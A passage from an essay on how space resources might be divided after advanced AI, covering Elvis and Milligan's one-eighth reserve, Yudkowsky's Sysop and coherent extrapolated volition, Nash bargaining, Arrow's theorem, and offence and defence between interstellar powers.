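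Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because consumption that keeps doubling goes from an eighth of the resources to all of them in three doublings. At 3.5% growth, roughly the historical rate for iron, each doubling takes 20 years, so an economy that reached the one-eighth mark would have 60 years left to learn to live without new material. They think people are bad at noticing exponential growth until the last three doublings, so they want the warning to come before those begin.

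The allowance is still enormous. They estimate that the asteroid belt holds about 10⁹ billion tonnes of iron, and an eighth of that is over a million times Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tonnes. Yet a million is only 20 doublings, and at 3.5% growth they expect people to reach the limit in about 400 years. The formula behind such estimates is

t = ln(1 + gS/P) / g

where S is the stock of material, P is the amount people use in the first year and g is the continuous growth rate. The table takes an eighth of the belt's iron as S and the 2.2 billion tonnes of ore that people mined in 2016 as P.

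| Growth in iron use | Years until the limit | Years left after that |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | About 700 | 105 |
| 3.5% a year | About 420 | 60 |
| 10% a year | About 160 | 22 |
| Doubling every six months | 13 | 1.5 |

The last row uses the six-month doubling time that Forethought mentions for an economy during an explosion in AI capability. Stopping at an eighth would then leave eighteen months to reorganise the economy, which is far too little, so an eighth is the wrong fraction for the Singularity even if it is right for ordinary growth. Sixty years' warning would require stopping 120 doublings before the end, which means never starting. A limit on the growth rate would do more good than a limit on the total.

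Finding more material would extend growth only briefly. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, which would add about 60 years at 3.5% growth, and the distant Oort cloud of comets would add about another 80.

An eighth is also hard to measure. Elvis and Milligan suggest counting surface area on planets and mass in the asteroid belt, and letting restraint in one place offset heavy use in another. Mercury has only about 5% of the mass of the solar system's solid bodies outside Earth, and about 7% of their surface, so someone could take the whole planet apart, surround the Sun with collectors and stay within the limit. Elvis and Milligan do say that unusual places may need stronger protection, but the rule itself would not stop one company from capturing nearly all the Sun's energy.

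A reserve also protects iron better than sunlight, because unmined iron remains available to the next generation, while uncaptured sunlight is lost.

Some people would protect other worlds for their own sake. The astronomer Woodruff Sullivan holds that humans should do no physical or biological harm to any planetary body. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, rejects the comparison with wilderness and describes the solar system as a place still under construction, with life on Earth as part of that construction. On this view people may still choose to preserve a place, but they need a practical reason.

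Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life and turning everything else into whatever has the most moral value. They argue that neither side would lose much, since preserving even the whole Milky Way would set aside only about a billionth of the starlight within reach. The compromise is attractive to people who mainly want to be left alone, but it postpones the argument for everyone else, because someone still has to decide what has the most value.

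### What waiting costs

Waiting would forfeit only a tiny share of the available resources. Ord estimates that only about three galaxies a year move out of reach, and a century of unused sunlight is about one part in 50 million of the Sun's remaining output. People alive now would lose the most, since many would die before a long pause ended. They could still become very rich on Earth's own sunlight, so MacAskill sees a ban on seizing space resources partly as a way to slow industrial growth, holding it to about a billionth of the level the Sun allows.

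Cheating is a more serious problem. Suppose ten countries keep a pause and each expects a tenth of what it preserves. A country that cared only about its expected winnings should break the pause if its chance of taking everything exceeded one in ten. If its satisfaction rose only with the square root of its holdings, the chance would have to exceed 32%. MacAskill makes the same point about sharing the gains from superintelligence, where a guaranteed 80% of a huge prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This reasoning works for a government that wants security and comfort, but not for a leader who wants to be the only one left.

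Rockets and solar collectors are much harder to hide than software, so countries could watch one another and respond to a small breach before it grew. But a country could use research missions that the pause permits to gain most of the advantages of starting early, then leave the agreement with a lead nobody could close. A Forethought podcast from November 2026 lists these advantages, including the best orbits, more chances to improve designs, and material that nobody has to launch from Earth.

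The remaining drawback is that the trustee of an undivided universe would control more than any owner in history, and trustees have mismanaged much smaller holdings. The US government held Native American plots in trust after the Dawes Act and collected the rent from ranchers and oil companies. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996 because officials could not account for the money, and the government agreed in 2009 to pay $3.4 billion. Elvis and Milligan would rely on continuing negotiation among many interested parties, partly because they doubt that one authority could ever control the whole solar system.

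An expiring mandate limits what a trustee can do, but its effect depends on what happens if the parties fail to renew it. If the ban on claiming resources ends with the mandate, the country best placed to take them has a strong incentive to block renewal. If the ban continues, the trustee and anyone content with the current arrangement can delay a settlement indefinitely. Intelsat's members kept the interim agreements in force until the new ones were ready, which worked because the dominant member was willing to finish the talks.

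## Why a friendly AI that carries out preferences may not settle ownership

A friendly AI would by definition not lose the accounts or favour its friends, as human trustees can, and it could keep track of what billions of people want. Some writers have therefore hoped that such an AI could manage space resources without people first having to agree on rules of ownership. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed two versions of this idea, three years apart.

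### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a future that depends on a "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People would have to go through the Sysop to move a rock, just as a program has to go through the operating system to change a file. The Sysop would carry out almost any request, but it would refuse those that broke a few rules of citizenship, such as requests to kill someone, upgrade someone's mind against their will, or use more than one's share of the solar system's resources.

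People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled and might never notice the Sysop. But if someone tried to turn that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail.

Yudkowsky's argument for one Sysop instead of many independent AIs starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of minds live inside separate computers called polises. If attacking is easier than defending, a single aggressive AI among many peaceful ones could take over all the others, and sooner or later somebody would build one. If defending is easier, the rulers of one polis could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could stop them. A Sysop underneath all the polises would prevent both outcomes.

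Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to ignore how much money people had and offer each of the six billion people then alive a choice between a six-billionth of the solar system and staying on Earth. Those who stayed would inherit the planet, which seemed fair to Yudkowsky if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth does of the solar system's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people would be enough. If the Sun doesn't count, Earth has about 0.2% of the remaining mass, and about 13 million people would have to stay.

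The gap between 18,000 and 13 million shows how much depends on the unit. By mass, a six-billionth of the solar system is about a third of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium in the Sun, and few people would value a tonne of that as highly as a tonne of Earth. Someone has to decide what a share consists of before the Sysop can stop anyone from taking more than their share.

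The scenario therefore fully answers the enforcement question but assumes an answer to the ownership question. In a March 2001 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would program a Sysop as such. He was predicting that a friendly superintelligence would choose this arrangement, including the equal shares, and would drop it if a better one turned up.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The later version, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), deals more directly with who decides. It begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

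The AI would work out the volition of everyone alive by estimating what they would want under four changes:

- If they knew more, as in Fred's case.
- If they thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week of thought.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition.
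- If they had grown up farther together. The AI would model people arguing with and influencing one another, instead of each one thinking alone.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen, and where people's future choices were unpredictable, it would leave their options open. If the wishes were too chaotic to read, it would stop and call a programmer or shut itself down.

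Yudkowsky intended this procedure mainly to find out what people would want to replace it with, not to run the world for ever. The replacement might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. The result for property could be anything from a free market to its abolition, and Yudkowsky mentions the end of private property among the changes that might shock people today. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky insists that designers should not build in political ideas they happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism.

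The best argument for CEV is that rivals could accept it. Yudkowsky imagines terrorist programmers, careful enough to build a friendly AI, asking what advice they would give an enemy doing the same work. They couldn't expect the enemy to program the terrorists' religion into the machine. They would probably tell the enemy to distrust present opinions and consult an improved version of everyone. If that advice is good, they should follow it too. People who expected their wishes to count would have less reason to race for control of the first superintelligence, or for the Sun.

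CEV handles disagreements about facts well. If two people want to mine an asteroid by different methods because one of them is wrong about the chemistry, an AI that knows the chemistry can satisfy both. It is harder for CEV to settle a disagreement about who should own the asteroid.

### Two people and ten units

Suppose Ruth and Tom are the only people interested in ten units of sunlight. Each wants as many as possible and values the tenth as much as the first. Neither is mistaken about anything. An AI that offered to satisfy each of them within their own domain would not help, because they disagree about how large each domain should be.

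The mathematician John Nash gave the standard solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It begins with what each person would have if they failed to agree. Call these starting claims a for Ruth and b for Tom. The solution is the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

(Ruth's units − a) × (Tom's units − b)

Since the units must add up to ten, the answer in this case is simple. Both people keep their starting claims and split whatever is left equally, so

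Ruth's units = a + (10 − a − b)/2

| Starting claims (Ruth, Tom) | Units left to share | Ruth ends with | Tom ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 6, 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 6, 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Every row is efficient, meaning no sunlight is wasted and neither person could gain without the other losing. Efficiency therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer a split of 5 and 5 to one of 8 and 2. The starting claims decide the result, and Nash's method takes those claims as given.

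Ruth might have a claim to six units because her machines arrived first, because she owned shares in an AI company, or because a treaty allotted them to her. The view that nobody owns any sunlight until everyone has agreed makes both claims zero, and it is close to the argument for equal shares. Each theory of ownership in the earlier sections is in effect a way to fill in the first column. A friendly AI could calculate the other three columns perfectly, but it would still need one of those theories to fill in the first.

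The AI would be very useful once initial ownership was settled. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade their way to an efficient use of resources whoever held the rights at the start. A superintelligence that knew everyone's wishes could make bargaining almost free. But Coase's argument leaves open who ends up rich.

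Private virtual worlds would remove some conflicts. Ruth and Tom could each live under a simulated Sun and believe, if they wished, that they owned all of it. That would satisfy people who care only about their experiences, but not someone who wanted the real Sun. Every simulation would also need energy, so Ruth and Tom would still have to divide the ten units.

Yudkowsky saw a version of this difficulty in 2004. Asked why the AI should not simply grant each person's own wish, he replied that programmers would first have to write rules for separating people's wishes and for what happens when they interact, and that any mistake in those rules would be permanent. This is a good reason to start with a collective procedure, because it can later choose to give everyone a private domain, while people locked into private domains cannot choose a collective procedure. But the collective procedure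 then has to settle the starting claims.

### Adding up satisfaction

An AI could ignore starting claims and give each unit to whoever would get more satisfaction from it. Utilitarians have long recommended something like this. The AI would need a common scale to compare a point of Ruth's satisfaction with a point of Tom's, and a small change in that scale can change the whole allocation.

The table shows how an AI that maximises the total would divide the ten units. In the third column, satisfaction rises by the same amount with each unit. In the fourth, it rises with the square root of the units, so each additional unit adds less.

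| Ruth's scale | Tom's scale | Steady satisfaction (Ruth, Tom) | Square-root satisfaction (Ruth, Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Every division ties | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10, 0 | 8, 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10, 0 | 9.9, 0.1 |

If each extra unit adds as much satisfaction as the last, doubling Ruth's scale gives her everything. If each extra unit adds less than the last, she doesn't get everything, but the doubling still moves three units from Tom to her.

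Nobody can find the right scale by watching what people choose. Suppose Ruth is equally happy to take five units for certain or toss a coin for ten units or nothing. Her preference fits a scale on which ten units are worth 10 points and five are worth 5, but it fits equally well if they are worth 20 and 10. Doubling all of Ruth's numbers never changes a prediction about what she will do. Nash's method doesn't need a common scale because doubling Ruth's numbers doubles the product for every possible division, so the best division stays the same. An AI therefore needs either a common scale or starting claims, but it doesn't need both.

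A superintelligence might learn more about people's preferences from their brains than from their choices. Almost everyone agrees that a starving person gains more from a loaf of bread than a billionaire does, and an AI could probably make many such comparisons better than any human. It is much less clear that brain scans could establish whether Ruth's wish for a galaxy full of her descendants is twice as strong as Tom's wish for an empty one. The AI could measure the activity in each brain exactly, but someone would still have to decide how much activity in Ruth's brain counts as equal to a given amount in Tom's.

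One common way to compare people's preferences is to give each person's best possible outcome a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Suppose there are ten units to divide, and Tom needs only two to be completely satisfied, while Ruth wants all ten. Each of Tom's first two units adds 0.5 to his score, and each of Ruth's adds only 0.1, so the total score is highest when Tom gets two units and Ruth gets eight. This split depends on deciding that everyone's complete satisfaction is equally important, and Ruth could object that she has much more to lose.

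CEV has the same problem. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Each member of the minority would then have to count more than six times as much as each member of the majority. Yudkowsky gives no formula for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Later in the essay he treats these rules about strength and agreement as optional, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

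The AI might avoid measuring strength by using only the order in which people rank the options. Suppose that three people rank three policies for the Sun:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First claims | Equal shares | Common ownership |
| B | Equal shares | Common ownership | First claims |
| C | Common ownership | First claims | Equal shares |

Two of the three prefer first claims to equal shares, two prefer equal shares to common ownership, and two prefer common ownership to first claims, so under majority voting every option loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while also following unanimous preferences, ranking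 each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoiding making one person a dictator.

Arrow's theorem applies to a superintelligence as much as to a parliament, since it concerns logic, not the difficulty of counting votes. But it shows less than people sometimes claim, because Arrow required a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and an AI would face only one set, which might contain no circle. The AI could consider how strongly people hold their preferences as well as how they rank them, but it would then need the common scale again to compare them.

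### Whether to take the Sun apart

Ruth and Tom each care only about their own units. Many people also care about what others do with theirs, so their wishes extend to everyone else's units.

A 2025 online debate about dismantling the Sun shows how deep such conflicts could go. One side pointed out that the Sun contains more than 99% of the solar system's matter and wastes most of its energy on empty space. Machines could lift the material out, use it far more efficiently, and give Earth an artificial light that looked exactly like the Sun but needed less than a billionth of its present output.

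Others in the debate were horrified. They thought that most people would want the real Sun to survive, however good the copy was, and that a society could dismantle it within a few decades only by overruling almost everybody. One imagined a dictatorship removing the Amish by force. Another participant replied that such feelings would fade over generations, and that keeping the Sun intact would leave everyone who wanted to stay in a human body relatively poor. The objectors answered that people on Earth would already have all the material goods they could use, and that those who wanted more matter could take it from other stars.

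An AI could not solve this by giving each side its own domain, because there is only one Sun and the objectors' wish is about what happens to it. If the AI counted only people's wishes about their own lives, it would ignore the objectors, along with anyone who wanted to preserve a rainforest they would never visit. If it also counted all their other wishes, it would have to count a bigot's wish that the neighbours stop practising their religion. Most people would want it to count some of these other wishes but not all, and that requires a view about which things are other people's business.

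One participant proposed a market in which everyone alive would receive an equal part of the universe, and people who loved the Sun could pay the others to leave it alone. The participant calculated that 160 people could pay for each year of delay by giving up a tenth of their wealth, so 32,000 people could protect the Sun for two centuries. The Amish population is many times larger than that.

The proposal is attractive because the objectors could easily afford it, but it makes them pay to keep something they already enjoy. If people on Earth began with a right to an intact Sun, those who wanted to dismantle it would have to buy their consent, and someone in the debate predicted that Earth would refuse to sell. Whether the Sun survived could therefore depend on which side had to pay the other, which again depends on their starting claims.

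Protected domains can even conflict with wishes that everyone shares. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives the example of a prude, a lewd person and one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, and would least like nobody to read it. If each decides for themselves, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead. An AI trying to satisfy everyone would have to force the book on the prude or override the one preference that both people share.

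### Whose wishes, and how far ahead

Before an AI can combine people's wishes, someone has to tell it whose wishes to include and how much to alter them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different final arrangements, each of which would be good by its own standards.

He would begin with the billions of people alive at the time and let them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. That choice favors the people already included, who might have to give up resources to admit anyone else.

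Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that most people are selfish even after extrapolation. If 80% of humanity were selfish and 20% were kind, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority. Or it might let owners of computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating minds in order to torture them. No voter would lose anything by this, so only people who cared about the victims would oppose it. Such a policy would make computers a form of absolute private property and bring back the torture that the Sysop was supposed to prevent.

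Yudkowsky decides against writing in a bill of rights to exclude such outcomes, because programmers who fix the result have in effect taken over the world. He also thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. If the judge rejected it, the programmers might try another starting definition, up to about three in all. This seems a weak protection for a minority, since the judge might belong to the majority or fail to understand what the AI showed them. But a bill of rights would not remove the difficulty, because someone would have to choose the rights too.

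How far an AI extrapolates people's wishes matters as much as whose wishes it extrapolates. Yudkowsky distinguishes wishes people would agree with as soon as someone explained them, wishes they would accept only after long education, and wishes their present selves would find incomprehensible. The two sides in the debate about the Sun disagreed about this distance. Asked today, most people would probably want to keep the Sun. After a thousand years of life and study, they might regard it as an inefficient source of light. An AI that extrapolated a short distance would leave the Sun alone, and one that went further might dismantle it. Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves should find it easier to forbid than to command would favour leaving it alone, at least at first.

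A dishonest government could also use extrapolation as an excuse. One participant in the debate worried that rulers might forcibly raise people's intelligence until they agreed with the rulers' plans, then announce that this was what they had wanted all along. Yudkowsky, who warns against the same abuse, thinks no politician should claim to be acting on a person's deeper wishes if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. He trusts a well-built AI to extrapolate further than he would allow a human to, but the people affected would struggle to tell an honest extrapolation from a convenient one.

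### People who rewrite what they want

If the AI gives more to people who want more, people benefit from wanting more. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Nobody like that exists today, but people who could edit their own minds might turn themselves into utility monsters.

Lying to a superintelligence about one's satisfaction would presumably fail, but changing oneself would not be lying. Suppose Ruth and Tom have no starting claims, and each gets satisfaction equal to the square root of the units they receive. An AI that maximises their total satisfaction would split ten units equally. If Ruth then alters her brain so that she really feels twice as much satisfaction from every amount, the AI gives her eight of the ten.

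Nash's method prevents that trick but not a subtler one. If Ruth changes herself so that each extra unit satisfies her as much as the last, while each extra unit still satisfies Tom less, the product of their gains is greatest when she has about 6.7 units and he has 3.3. If Tom makes the same change, they return to five each, and both have become greedier without gaining any units. Parents, churches and governments could have a similar effect by teaching children to want as much territory as possible.

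The AI could go by everyone's wishes as of a set date and ignore later changes. People who knew the date in advance would have a reason to edit their own desires before it. A date already past would prevent this, but the AI would also ignore the new wishes of people who had honestly changed their minds. Alternatively, the AI could ask whether the earlier Ruth would have wanted the new desire for its own sake, apart from the extra sunlight. That is a sensible test, though a sincere convert to some expansionist religion might pass it.

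Yudkowsky hoped that individual choices would affect the result only in ways too complicated for anyone to exploit. With billions of people, that might work. But a rule that is harder to exploit is also harder for ordinary people to check, and they are likely to want to check a rule that divides the galaxies. Equal shares avoid the problem because a person's share doesn't depend on what they want.

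### Whether people would come to agree

These problems all arise when wishes conflict, so the most hopeful reply is that a better-informed humanity would have fewer conflicts. Yudkowsky argues that some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argues that hateful wishes tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things. People like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, want compatible things, so their wishes reinforce each other.

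In the debate about the Sun, one participant first argued that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies out of reach, though at Ord's rate of three a year the loss would be about six. Another then pointed out that launching probes takes so little sunlight that people could settle the universe without taking the Sun apart. The first participant accepted this and dropped the argument from lost galaxies. Better information resolved much of the dispute within a few exchanges, but the two sides still disagreed about what should eventually happen to the Sun because their values differed.

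People can also be in conflict because they want the same thing. Immanuel Kant tells how King Francis I of France declared himself in complete harmony with the emperor Charles V because both wanted Milan. Ruth and Tom have the same kind of conflict. Even if they knew everything about the sunlight and thought about it for a million years, each would still want all ten units.

A better reply is that people have wishes about fairness as well as about sunlight. Ruth may want eight units but believe that five would be fair. If she wishes she were a fairer person, extrapolation should give that belief more weight than her desire for eight. If Tom thinks the same way, the AI can divide the units equally without relying on its own theory of fairness. This would probably settle some cases, since almost nobody, on reflection, would approve of one person taking the whole Sun.

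A friendly AI that carries out people's preferences would not obviously settle cases where their views of fairness differ. Ruth may sincerely believe that her machines earned the first six units, in which case she isn't being greedy when she asks for eight. Philosophers who agree about the facts have argued about original acquisition for decades and still disagree. They might converge if they had as much time as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would allow, but nobody has a strong reason to be confident that they would.

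People could also agree about everything urgent and still disagree about ownership. If most of them want a safe and comfortable life, as earlier sections suggested, the AI could provide it with a tiny part of the Sun's output before anyone settled who owned the rest. That would remove most of the suffering from the conflict and probably most of the anger. But people whose wishes have no natural limit would still be arguing over nearly all the resources there are. For example, one person might want to create as many happy minds as possible, while another wants the galaxies left untouched.

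Yudkowsky accepts that people might want nothing coherent, and says that in that case the AI must not force an answer. He guesses that CEV should give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to do the rest themselves. By this standard, CEV could succeed completely, preventing disasters and protecting everyone, without settling who owns the galaxies.

### Leaving the answer to a wiser AI

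The reader of *AI 2040* who asked why the delegates did not have their AIs work out all of moral philosophy also argued that an AI can be superhuman at engineering without being good at philosophy, and that the scenario seemed to assume the second skill would come with the first. A scenario author replied that making AIs philosophically competent might indeed be very hard and wished the team had written more about it. In the scenario, people work alongside roughly human-level AIs for many years, and the authors hope they would make progress on the problem in that time.

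The central uncertainty about this approach is whether people could tell if the AI's answer was right. They can check a proof or a rocket without relying on the AI's opinion, but they have no similar test for a theory of who should own Andromeda, so they would find it hard to distinguish a wise answer from a persuasive one. If there is a correct answer that any careful thinker would reach, several AIs built in different ways might reach it independently, and their agreement would be evidence for it. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory to be found. If he is right, people would have to decide who should own what instead of discovering the answer.

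Another reader of *AI 2040* was dismayed that people no longer discussed CEV in conversations like this one. A third agreed that they should, but said that the scenario needed a plan that a fairly smart person could read in one paragraph and recognise as fair, and that nobody had written that paragraph for CEV. Someone suggested one sentence, roughly that people would get a warning whenever they would certainly regret not having had one. The third reader thought this was a good start, but pointed out that CEV would act on people's later wishes as well as warn them.

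The same reader reported a common objection, that a version of oneself who had thought for a thousand years might have become a stranger. The reader tentatively suggested asking what that future self would do if it were trying to help the present one, and acting only where many simulated futures agreed. The results would then be easier to accept, since a future self who no longer cared about the Sun might still protect it for a present self who did. This would do less for Ruth and Tom, because their future selves would each be trying to help a different person.

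Requiring a plan that people can understand favours simple rules. A rule that gives each person two galaxies is easy to explain and check, though a wiser humanity might not choose it. CEV might produce a better plan, but people would have to take it largely on trust, and those who received least would have the most reason to doubt it.

An AI still working out the answer would also need a rule for the meantime. If it let people claim stars while it deliberated, the first claimants might already hold them by the time it finished. If it stopped them, it would be keeping space as a commons before anyone had voted for that. Yudkowsky's preference for leaving options open favors stopping them, but anyone who already had machines on the way to Mercury would see that as a decision against them.

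## Political order when individuals are stronger than governments

Stopping someone whose machines are already on the way to Mercury takes a force stronger than those machines. If governments no longer had such a force, a rule for dividing space resources would have little effect unless something else could enforce it.

The classic account of why people need an enforcer is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in the respect that matters most, because even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others. Without a government, he thought, people fight over goods, over reputation, and out of fear that someone else will strike first. They have no property, only what they can get and keep. "Where there is no common power, there is no law", Hobbes wrote, and where there is no law, nothing is unjust. His remedy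 was for everyone to submit to a sovereign strong enough to frighten them into keeping their agreements.

The argument for accepting a sovereign relies on the facts that any ordinary person can kill any other and that none can beat an army alone. Self-copying machines could change both. Someone with a perfect defence would have little reason to accept a sovereign, and someone with an unstoppable weapon could threaten the sovereign as easily as they could threaten anybody else. A person with both would be the sovereign, whether or not other people had agreed to it.

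Hobbes thought individuals needed a ruler over them but kings did not, because even when kings stood armed against one another, their subjects could still work and live in reasonable safety. Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) attributes this difference partly to the fact that a state is much harder to kill than a person, who has to sleep. An individual whose AI keeps watch all night might be more like a state than an ordinary person in this respect. Whether such individuals need a common enforcer (any body, human or AI, that can compel everyone to obey the same rules) therefore depends partly on how well they can protect themselves.

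### When one person can destroy a city

Dividing the Sun equally would not keep individuals weak. One nine-billionth of its output is equivalent to about ten megatons of TNT every second, or nearly 700 Hiroshima bombs. It therefore matters a great deal whether owners control the energy itself or only receive rent for it, because physical control would let any one of them destroy a city at any time.

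Bostrom considered a world like this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and batteries, and a few people would have used the discovery even though most never would.

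The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose that in any given year, one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could.

| People who could destroy a city | Average time between attacks | If police stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million years | 100 million years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| 1 million | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 8 billion | 11 hours | About six weeks |

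In the last row, the world would still lose about eight cities a year even if police caught 99 out of 100 attackers, which would be extraordinary by present standards.

Bostrom hypothesises that some future technology will probably devastate civilisation unless people first build much stronger institutions, though he does not claim to know that such a technology exists. People would need policing that could stop nearly any individual from causing mass harm, and global governance that could stop states from harming everyone. As an example of such policing, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. He recognises that a government could abuse the power this would give it.

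### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The table assumes that victims can't protect themselves. If they can, a weapon that anyone could build would do much less harm. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren (2025), analysed this for an extreme case, a war between a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and one that uses all the energy of Andromeda.

The attacker has three kinds of weapon. Lasers give no warning, because nothing travels faster than their light, and a beam with a large part of a galaxy's power could blow Earth apart within milliseconds. Missiles close to light speed are slower but can steer towards a target as they approach. Invasion ships have to brake for thousands of years before they arrive, which would reveal their position to everyone.

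An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the defender has 5 million years to move. The defender can also push an approaching missile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did.

Both defences weaken at short range. The table below assumes that a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after the attacker last saw it. Each laser shot destroys everything within 300 kilometres of the point it is aimed at, and the missiles travel at 90% of light speed.

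| Attacker's distance | Age of the attacker's information when the beam lands | How far the habitat may have drifted | Laser shots needed to cover that area | Warning of a missile, if seen at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light minutes, about the greatest distance from Earth to Mars | 40 minutes | 2.4 kilometres | 1 | About 2 minutes |
| 4.2 light years, the nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 kilometres | 800,000 | Under 6 months |
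| 2.5 million light years, Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometres | 3 × 10¹⁷ | About 280,000 years |

At a thousand shots a second, the fastest rate Beren suggests, the attacker at the nearest star would cover the area in about 13 minutes, while the attacker in Andromeda would need about nine million years. Real habitats could dodge faster than a slow walk, but the rows would still differ greatly. Beren similarly concludes that defence has a strong advantage between galaxies and only a small one between neighbouring stars.

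The podcaster Rob Wiblin draws the hopeful conclusion that the universe could become a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Like Hanson, he expects conquerors to lose more than they gain, and he thinks even an attacker who hated its neighbours could probably get more from them by negotiating.

The civilisation Beren considers safe takes stars apart and spreads their hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, because anything that stays near a star is easy to hit. A Dyson swarm is one of the easiest targets, so people who had divided the Sun's light among themselves would own something hard to defend.

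*Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) is more pessimistic than Beren about war in space. It argues that an attacker can send an asteroid from almost any direction, and that the victims may be unable to strike back and may never learn who did it. The two disagree less than this suggests, since Beren also thinks that planets are nearly defenceless. Beren leaves out spying, hacking and persuasion, and expects hacking to favour the defender in the long run. If that is wrong, an attacker could hack a person's own machines and use them to kill that person.

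Some dangers would get past any defence. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might start a bubble of different physics that grew at light speed and destroyed everything it reached, a process called vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger this deliberately. The estimate is a guess about unfinished physics, but a much smaller probability would still matter. If people settled all 400 billion stars of the Milky Way, and each system had one chance in a trillion per century of causing such a disaster, one would occur about every 250 years on average.

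### Independent powers that deter one another

Some people would accept a world of many independent powers, each safe because attacking it would harm the attacker too much. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended this view for nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that a government facing a nuclear rival becomes more careful because it can see how badly a war would end, and that a gradual spread of the weapons might make the world safer.

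This order does not require everyone to trust one ruler. It also keeps political mistakes local, because a cruel or foolish power controls only its own territory, and its neighbours can try something else.

Deterrence works when the victim can identify the attacker and strike back, and when the attacker cares about the result. Governments usually care, because a decision to attack involves many people, most of whom want to live. But a threat of retaliation would not stop individuals who don't care, such as the many mass shooters who expect to die.

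The number of pairs that have to stay at peace also grows quickly. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and a million nuclear individuals would make about 500 billion. Over long distances, retaliation can come too late to deter an attack. If Andromeda attacked the Milky Way with lasers, the earliest reply would land five million years after the first shot, so a ruler who cared about only the next million years would have no reason to fear it.

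Deterrence could also protect the wrong people. Someone who could trigger vacuum decay might threaten to do it if anybody interfered with them, and other powers would have to take the threat seriously.

### Communities that anyone may leave

Another group would rather have many voluntary communities than many armed powers. Nozick proposed a version of this, the framework for utopia, at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought no single kind of society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner. In his framework, people could found any community they liked, even one with strict or communist rules, as long as members could leave. Bad communities would lose members, and others would copy the good ones. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another and enforce the right to leave.

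Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a free society as a group of islands in a sea of toleration, with no common authority that could impose its idea of justice on all of them. A community has authority over its members because they go along with it, and they are free as long as they may leave, even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. Many people will find this view harsh, but Kukathas thinks a state with the power to correct every community is more dangerous than the communities it would correct.

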